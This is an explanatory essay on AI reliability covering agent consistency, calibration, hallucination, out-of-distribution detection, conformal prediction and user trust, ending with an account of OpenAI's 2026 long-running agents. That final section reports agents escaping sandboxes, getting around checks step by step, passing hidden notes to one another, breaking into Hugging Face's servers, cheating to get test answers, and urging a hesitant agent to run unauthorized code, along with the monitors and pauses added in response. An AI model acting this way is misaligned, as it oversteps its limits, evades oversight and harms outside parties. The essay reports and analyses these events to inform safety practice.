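*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence for agents. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 problems that require searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

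The researchers ran every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where a model allowed it, to exclude random sampling. They measured consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that the agent passes in all five runs or fails in all five scores 1, while a task that it passes in four scores 0.36.

This consistency measure distinguishes between agents that get the same score on an ordinary test. Suppose two agents each succeed 80 per cent of the time. The first always passes the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The second passes each task four times out of five, so its consistency is 0.36. An operator can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but no amount of experience with the second will reveal a task it can be relied on to pass.

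Consistency was low for all 15 models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways. Nguyen and Fithian found more uniform results for METR's models, so consistency probably depends a good deal on the kind of task. Five runs are also too few to measure consistency precisely. An agent with a one-half probability of passing each task would still score 0.2 on average.

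The researchers also altered the tasks. Most agents coped well when a tool returned an error or a database changed the format of its answers. They had more trouble with harmless rewording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", although the newest models did somewhat better. An operator might expect the opposite and spend its testing time on tool and database faults.

Models became more accurate over two years, but their reliability improved only a little overall. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages several qualities, and a different weighting might show more progress. The researchers also used only one agent program for each set of tasks, and a better one could give different results.

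Progress was clearer on serious mistakes, which the overall score leaves out. On τ-bench, recent models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, though a language model judged the violations and may have made errors. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A cap on the refunds an agent can issue without approval would limit the cost of these mistakes.

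Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the reliability an agent needs depends on how its output is used. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a good assistant to a programmer who reads its code, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds by itself.

### What a perfect score would establish

None of these tests has enough tasks to certify a very low failure rate, even for a model that made no mistakes. The table applies the 3/*n* formula for error-free records to each test, where *n* is the number of separate tasks.

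| Test | Separate tasks | Failure rate ruled out by a perfect score, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR's enlarged suite | 228 | Above 1.3% |
| GAIA | 165 | Above 1.8% |
| One of 30 difficulty levels for addition in Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues | About 105 | Above 3% |
| τ-bench, without the faulty tasks | 26 | Above 11% |

Repeated runs would not improve these figures much. Five runs of GAIA's 165 tasks make 825 attempts, which would rule out failure rates above 0.4 per cent if the attempts were independent. But five runs of one task mostly show how the model does on that task, and an operator wants to know about tasks nobody has tried yet.

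The general scales predict the chance of success rather than provide a record free of failures, so their calibration error is a better guide to what they could certify. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predicted chance was wrong by about 4 percentage points on average. The error may be smaller for predictions close to 100 per cent, but until somebody shows that, an operator should treat a prediction of 99 per cent success as compatible with 95. Even on familiar tasks, the average error was 1 point, which is as large as the failure rate implied by a 99 per cent prediction.

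Safety engineers work with much lower failure probabilities. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the strictest level of an international standard for safety equipment requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 separate tasks without a dangerous failure, more than 1,800 times as many as GAIA contains.

An operator that needs a model for one narrow job can learn more by testing it on that job than from these general tests. Suppose it wants a model to read the totals on its suppliers' invoices. It would learn almost nothing about how reliably the model does this from METR's 228 tasks. But if it checks the model's work on 300 invoices chosen at random from those it receives and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. That result would apply only to that version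 of the model and to similar invoices.

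## Whether the model or its user can tell that it is near its limit

An operator that has checked 300 invoices without finding a mistake can be fairly sure that the model misreads fewer than one in a hundred, but can't tell which ones. A warning at the moment of use would let the operator send the doubtful invoices to a clerk and accept the rest. The warning might come from the model itself, from software that examines its inputs, or from the person who reads its answer.

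### Stated confidence

An operator can simply ask a language model how sure it is of each answer. The reply is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right as often as its stated confidence implies:

*P*(correct | stated confidence = *c*) = *c*, for every value of *c*.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, stating 90 per cent confidence on half of them and 60 per cent on the other half. A calibrated model would get 90 of the first hundred right and 60 of the second. If it gets 81 and 57 right, it is overconfident by 9 points on the first group and 3 on the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, or 6 points in this case.

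A model's stated confidence helps a user decide which answers to check only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which the AUC measures. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 75 per cent confidence on every question, but the user couldn't tell from that which answers to check.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. An operator who relied on the stated confidence would expect 12 wrong answers in every hundred rather than the actual 21.

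The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. The researchers tested this with a task whose difficulty they could control. They gave a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked it for the age at death and the probability that its answer was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the real probability from US government life tables. For the hardest version, within one year, the models' probabilities averaged 34.2 per cent, while the real figure was 9.6 per cent. For the easiest, within 20 years, they averaged 80.5 per cent, while the real figure was 92.0 per cent.

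Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. The pattern makes it hard for an operator to correct the model's stated confidence. If the model is right 92 per cent of the time on routine invoices when it states 80 per cent confidence, the operator might add 12 points. On difficult invoices, where the model is overconfident, that correction would increase the error.

Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated on the life-table test. Their expected calibration error averaged about 4 points, compared with 15 for the others. But the difficulty in this test is visible in the question, since a one-year range is obviously harder to hit than a twenty-year range. Invoices don't usually have such a clear sign of how hard they are to read.

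Newer models have had mixed results. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 200 multiple-choice questions that they had kept private. A quarter of the questions were about details that only someone present could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25 per cent confidence each time would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, but five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser would.

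ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on how much a model knows. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 70 per cent of the time, and always said so, would score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. That is worse than the guesser's score, so a score above 0.1875 does not prove that a model is badly calibrated. A score above 0.25 does, because no calibrated model can average more than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. It was one of Google's newest models in the study and did worse than the company's previous generation, so an operator can't assume that an upgrade will improve the confidence figures.

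The model's settings also matter. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning effort and 0.141 at its lowest. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code in March 2026, users complained about the quality of the answers. A similar change could also make stated confidence less reliable, and users would be much less likely to notice that.

### Why models guess

A model that is unsure could also decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that developers have trained models not to. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

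Part of their explanation concerns pre-training. To produce only true statements, a model would in effect have to be able to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the share of a newly pre-trained model's statements that are false:

false statements ≥ 2 × sorting error − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

The sorting error is how often the model's probabilities give the wrong answer when used to sort an equal mixture of true and false statements. *V* and *E* are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and *δ* measures miscalibration and is normally small after pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only guess when sorting dates for a birthday missing from its training data, which gives a sorting error of one half. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is tiny and the limit is close to 1. Kalai and colleagues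 also show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But developers compare models on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with even a 1 per cent chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention, so developers who train models to do well on these benchmarks reward guessing.

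Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in their instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, so it should abstain.

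The argument that ordinary scoring rewards guessing is hard to dispute. It is less certain that new scoring rules would make models much more willing to abstain, because Kalai and colleagues did not report training a model under such rules. Scoring may not be the only cause of guessing, since Michael and colleagues point out that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones.

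An operator can apply the same formula to its own work. For example, if paying a misread invoice costs nine times as much as automatic reading saves on a correct one, the operator should accept only answers that are more than 90 per cent likely to be right. It will probably do better to ask the model for its confidence as a number and apply this threshold itself than to tell the model to abstain when unsure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite research that found training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions, although reasoning models did better at stating their confidence in the life-table test.

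### Signals inside the model

A model's stated confidence is text, which it generates in the same way as the rest of its answer. The calculations behind the text may be more informative. One signal is the entropy of the next token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

If a model gives four possible answers probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If it gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.85 bits, and an operator might want to check the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) give confidence ratings close to the maximum over 90 per cent of the time, whether or not their answers are right. Entropy separates their right and wrong answers substantially better than these ratings do.

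Token probabilities are a less useful signal when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael and colleagues explain that once a model has written "the answer should be C", it will give C a very high probability as its final answer, however weak the reasoning was. In GPT-4o and two Llama models, they found that token probabilities and stated confidence were about equally well calibrated.

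Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes before it produces any probabilities, treating them as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in this space that gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether the answer is right. The model's stated confidence depends on a different direction, nearly perpendicular to the first (their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). The model's internal state therefore contains information about its accuracy that is largely missing from its stated confidence.

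The researchers used the first direction to correct the second. They read the accuracy estimate and then altered the model's internal numbers until its stated confidence matched the estimate. This substantially reduced the calibration error in every model they tested.

Few operators can do this themselves, because it requires access to the model's internal calculations, and API customers receive only text and sometimes a few token probabilities. The supplier would have to offer it as a service. The accuracy estimate also comes from questions whose answers the researchers already knew, so it may be less reliable on very different questions. The method for shifting stated confidence, however, did carry over from one set of questions to another.

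### Detecting unusual inputs

A detector of unusual inputs checks whether an input resembles the training data, without using the model's answer. In the most direct version, developers train a second model to estimate how probable each input is. They run it on ordinary inputs and set a threshold that, say, 95 per cent of the estimates exceed. When the estimate for a new input falls below the threshold, the software flags the input for a person to check.

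An early test of this idea failed. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) tested models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, from a collection called SVHN, than to the kind of picture they had been trained on. A detector that flagged low-probability images would therefore have rated the house numbers as more typical than the animals and vehicles. The researchers found that the models seemed to respond to low-level statistics of the images rather than to what the images showed.

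An outcome can be more probable than any other and still be very unusual. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many sequences with about 60 heads that nearly every real result is one of them, and anybody who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin. An image has thousands of pixels, so a very plain image may likewise have a high probability and still look nothing like the training data.

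Later detectors handled the house numbers much better, but sometimes only under the conditions of the original test. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) repeated the test with the house numbers made darker or brighter. One detector, which compared the probabilities from two models, had an AUC of 0.95 at normal brightness. At 1.8 times that brightness, its AUC fell to 0.31, meaning it usually rated the house numbers as more ordinary than the animals and vehicles. The researchers' own detector stayed between 0.81 and 0.97. Detectors also have safe operating limits, and the people who rely on them may know those limits no better than they know the model's.

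Detecting unusual inputs also has theoretical limits. A detector is learnable, roughly, if enough training data would bring it as close as one likes to the best possible performance. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in several settings detectors are not learnable. The basic difficulty is that a detector that works well on one kind of unusual input may work badly on another, and developers train it on ordinary inputs, from which they can't tell which kind will turn up.

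Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of training data required can depend on the case. The usual definition of learnability requires a single amount to be enough for every possible case. Their result helps explain why detectors often work reasonably well despite the theorems. It is less useful to an operator, who would have to know which case applied to know how much data was enough.

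Even a perfect detector would show only that an input was unusual. The model may still read a strange invoice correctly, and every unnecessary flag takes up a clerk's time.

### Answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a method that produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Let *X* be the input, *Y* the right answer, *C*(*X*) the set, and *α* the error rate that the operator will accept. The guarantee is:

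*P*(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*

Suppose a hospital has a model that assigns probabilities to diagnoses, and it wants a set of diagnoses that includes the right one 90 per cent of the time, so *α* is 0.1. For calibration, it takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose cases must not have been used to train the model. It gives each case a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The hospital sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. Say this score is 0.7. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the model gives pneumonia 0.5, bronchitis 0.35 and asthma 0.15, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis.

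The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 99 old patients and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. It has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets, which are a useful warning to the user.

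But the guarantee holds only on average across patients. Suppose nine-tenths of the patients are adults, whose sets include the right diagnosis 95 per cent of the time, and one-tenth are children, whose sets include it 45 per cent of the time. The overall rate is the guaranteed 90 per cent (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45), but the children's sets miss the right diagnosis more than half the time, so a doctor who treats children could not rely on them.

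If the hospital then opens a children's ward and half of its patients are children, the overall rate falls to 70 per cent, even though the model and threshold are unchanged and the model does just as well on each group as before. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this kind of failure, in which harder cases become more common. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) produced a similar one by resampling test images to change the proportions of diagnoses.

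The average is also taken over the different sets of calibration cases that could have been chosen. With only 99 cases, the true rate for a particular hospital will usually be between 83 and 95 per cent, even if nothing about its patients changes.

The COVID-19 pandemic provides a much more severe example. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied conformal prediction to several tasks affected by the pandemic, with a target of including the right answer in the prediction set 90 per cent of the time. On validation data similar to the training data, the sets included the right answer between 83.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time, depending on the task. On the shifted test data, the range was 12 to 100 per cent. Two standard statistical tests for distribution shift detected a change in every task, including those where the sets still worked well, so an operator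 would have known that the data had changed but not whether the sets were still reliable.

Researchers have proposed many repairs. The most dependable is to collect new calibration cases in the new setting and recalculate the threshold, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* recommends. But somebody has to establish the right answers for those cases, which may take weeks in a hospital. An easier method gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. In the hospital example, it would count the children among the 99 more heavily. This works if the hospital can estimate how its mix of patients has changed and has enough old cases of the kind that is now common.

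Other repairs use new cases whose right answers nobody knows yet. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own guesses in place of the missing answers, then adjusts for the model's uncertainty. In tests on images, this method recovered some of the lost reliability but produced larger sets of possible answers. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses such cases to estimate how far the success rate may have fallen, then tries to reduce the loss.

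Adaptive methods adjust the sets continually. Suppose that after each miss the software lowers its working value of *α* by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and after each success it raises *α* by 0.001. These changes balance when there is one miss for every nine successes, which is the 90 per cent target. The COVID-19 study found that a method of this kind restored the average success rate after a severe shift but made the sets substantially less informative. A set that lists every possible diagnosis always includes the right one, but it doesn't help the doctor choose among them. The software must also receive the right answer soon after each prediction.

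Each repair replaces exchangeability with some other assumption. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) surveys several, such as methods that let diagnoses become more or less common but require each one to look the same as before. That assumption might be reasonable for a seasonal rise in influenza, but it would have been a bad one in April 2020, when the link between fever and sepsis that Michigan's sepsis model relied on had changed. An operator has to decide which kind of change it is facing before it can know which guarantee applies.

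### What users notice

If the software gives no warning, the user may still notice that something is wrong. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested this with consultants from Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Their working paper appeared in September 2023. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

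Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) summarises the study, in which researchers randomly divided 758 consultants into three groups. One worked without AI, one used GPT-4, and one used GPT-4 after an overview of how to write prompts. GPT-4 did well on creative work such as developing a product, and the consultants who used it for this work finished 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced better results than those without it.

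The researchers designed the second task, a business case, so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants could solve it only by combining figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of them got it right. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports that the two groups with AI scored 70.6 and 60.0 per cent, an average drop of 19 percentage points. According to Business Data Solutions' *Jagged Frontier*, the group that had received the overview did worse. It attributes this to greater familiarity leading to greater reliance on GPT-4. That is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it.

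Most of these professionals' colleagues could solve the problem unaided, so GPT-4's answer must have caused many of them to get it wrong. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the case for its difficulty. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one might well solve the case.

Users have trouble telling when a model is near its limit, partly because they judge it as they would judge a person. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such judgements across 79 tasks, in subjects ranging from chemistry to moral philosophy. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate.

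For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. When they did, they usually had sensible reasons. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry made people doubt the model's answer about metabolism. But language models often break these patterns. Llama-2 correctly followed the positions of players who swapped places in one football puzzle but failed on an almost identical one. The model that could add 50-digit numbers but not 3,913 and 92 would have misled people in the same way.

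A more capable model can give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second is more capable because it can answer every question the first can, and more. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics and get wrong answers in single-variable calculus. A user of the first model would soon learn to give it only arithmetic.

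To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a small language model to predict people's judgements and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models. For a user willing to rely on a model that was more than 50 per cent likely to be right, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569. For a user who required 99 per cent, it scored lowest, at 0.379, but the other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392. The test used 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could explain such small differences. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4's large advantage disappeared when the user required 99 per cent.

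Users might be better at judging whether a model's answer is right if they could read its explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 participants and three models: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant read a question and the model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

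| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones only slightly better than chance, although the model's own probabilities were much more informative. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but did not help them tell whether it was right.

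Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of its questions right and PaLM2 got 50 per cent, so a person who knew roughly how accurate these models usually were would have overestimated them here. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

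Participants gave much lower estimates when the explanation began with "I am not sure". For responses selected because their wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Mark Steyvers, who led the study, told UC Irvine (2025) that "there’s a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". Matching the wording to the model's probabilities would be an easy way to reduce this disconnect.

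But it did not help participants find the right answers, because they knew too little about the subjects. When they rejected a model's multiple-choice answer and chose their own, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. A warning about a doubtful answer is much more useful to someone who can check it or pass it to an expert.

All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. People's trust may be better justified now that models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot. Only repeating the experiments with current models would show which effect is larger.

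### Errors that trigger no warning

Together, these signals can catch many errors. An invoice-reading model may give a low confidence score for a blurred scan, and a detector may flag an unfamiliar layout. If two numbers could each be the total, conformal prediction may return both. A clerk may notice a total of £4 million for a box of paper.

But suppose a supplier starts leaving tax out of the figure it labels "total" and changes nothing else on the invoice. The model has processed thousands of invoices like this one, so it returns the printed figure with high confidence, and its internal signals are probably no different from usual. The detector does not flag the page. The conformal set contains only the printed figure, which matches the invoice when the clerk checks. The relationship between the input and the right answer has changed, and none of these checks measures that relationship.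 They can also miss an error when nothing in the world has changed, if the model has learned something false about a familiar kind of case.

Adding more signals may not help much, because signals that depend on the same training data tend to miss the same errors. The operator can find such errors by taking a random sample of the answers that raised no warning and checking them against independent evidence, such as the supplier's own accounts. Many operators will be tempted to skip these checks, because a clerk has to spend time on the answers that look safest. The checks are also slow. Suppose that 1,000 invoices a week raise no warning, that ten of them are wrong, and that a clerk checks 30 at random each week. The clerk will find the first error after about three weeks on average, by which time the company will have paid the wrong amount on about thirty invoices.

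## OpenAI's long-running agents in 2026: rules written after incidents

An agent that works by itself for hours or days can do much more harm than a model that only totals invoices, because it runs programs and uses online services. OpenAI built several such agents in 2026 and kept rewriting its rules for them, usually after an agent had done something the old rules did not prevent. The company has published many of these rules and incidents, so the case is unusually well documented, but most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

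### A pause and a monitored return

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI designed to work for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff used it under monitoring. OpenAI had tested it beforehand, but the tests did not capture what such a persistent model might do. The usual controls for AI assistants also judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones.

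In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, although the benchmark's instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated computer it was working on, and published the results. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case, the model took a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable alone, to get around a check that had blocked it.

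OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. Engineers then replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account on 20 July, and reported no serious circumvention since access resumed.

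The severity ratings deserve some caution. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, which did nothing because it timed out. The damage would probably have stayed on that machine, so "low severity" is defensible. But if the rating is low because nothing happened, it reflects luck rather than the harm the command could have done.

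### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On the day it published that account, OpenAI linked its own agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking internal cybersecurity tests, which had weaker safeguards than those the account described.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in force since April 2025, required safeguards during development once a model reached the "Critical" level of capability. Below that level, it mainly covered deployment. The rule could therefore protect people from a model in development only if OpenAI recognized in time how capable the model was.

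OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It relied on sandboxes without internet access. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, but did not use it during these tests.

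In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in a shared software service, and some agents reached the internet later that month. An OpenAI team noticed both. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and security staff repaired and rebuilt it, which erased the notes. The leaders responsible for the repair did not know about the notes, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

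This case fits Wynne's description of technology as a collection of local cultures that communicate badly well. One group had seen agents exchanging messages, while another had an unreliable service and repaired it. Neither response was foolish given what each group knew, but the repair left the agents' behaviour unchanged.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI only learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

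The software flaws the agents used were new to everyone, so in that respect the incident resembles one of Downer's epistemic accidents. But OpenAI believed that its sandboxes were isolating the agents, and by late May one of its teams had evidence that they weren't. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of them.

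### What the agents were trying to do

In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier approaches as they worked longer.

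Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. But some had read online that the scoring program also checked whether a model had found the answer in the intended way, and they told the others. Many agents then kept working on Hugging Face's systems, apparently to pass this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so days of intrusion could not have raised their scores.

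This explanation is fairly convincing because it accounts for why the agents continued after they had the answer, which is otherwise strange. Hugging Face's staff reached a compatible view from their own records. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

Some agents refused to take part, writing that the activity was unethical or outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorized code, then ran it after another agent messaged it "GO". Watching a single agent would therefore not have reliably shown what the group would do. In a later test, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The safe operating limits thus depended on both the model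 and the software around it, and the July tests had left out much of that software.

The cause of these tendencies is harder to establish. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that unauthorized messages between agents and attempts to probe the system's limits both became more common as training went on. It believes the messages began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams.

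METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own 91-page analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That week includes the intrusion, so the two organizations could study how the agents collaborated and what the agents wrote about their aims. Because it excludes May and June, when the behaviour emerged, the account of how training produced that behaviour rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

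Even complete records might not show why a model acted, since it may not have written down its reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes models that state an intention to cheat in their chain of thought from models that leave it out.

### The August rules and their first test

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that uses reward signals, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. The company also kept its largest planned RL run on hold.

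Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new conditions required monitoring of all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring was estimated to add 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

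The second half-hour is the best part of the rule because it makes a lack of data a reason to stop. Dekker describes organizations that instead ask for more data before they change anything.

On 20 September an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions, although OpenAI had meant the run to be offline. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

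The half-hour limit in the August rule was not met in practice, but it isn't clear whether staff broke the rule or the alert fell outside it. OpenAI found that its monitoring had rated some similar cases less severe than expected. In some cases, its process had also treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that the agent had not got out.

OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the training pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. OpenAI abandoned the model involved, added two independent blocks on the route the agent had used, and revised its procedures for stopping a run. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a new control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.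 The control shortens the delay after someone decides to stop a run, but does not speed up the decision itself.

Detection had much improved. In July the agents had unintended internet access for about 11 days before an alert exposed them, compared with 15 minutes in September. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 15 minutes come from a case the new system caught, and OpenAI later found others that it had underrated.

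OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its expanded monitoring and got an alert more than 30 hours before the point when Hugging Face's systems were breached. This is weaker evidence than the September detection because OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitors better at recognizing the behaviour in that incident. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article on the October version of the system, also notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation.

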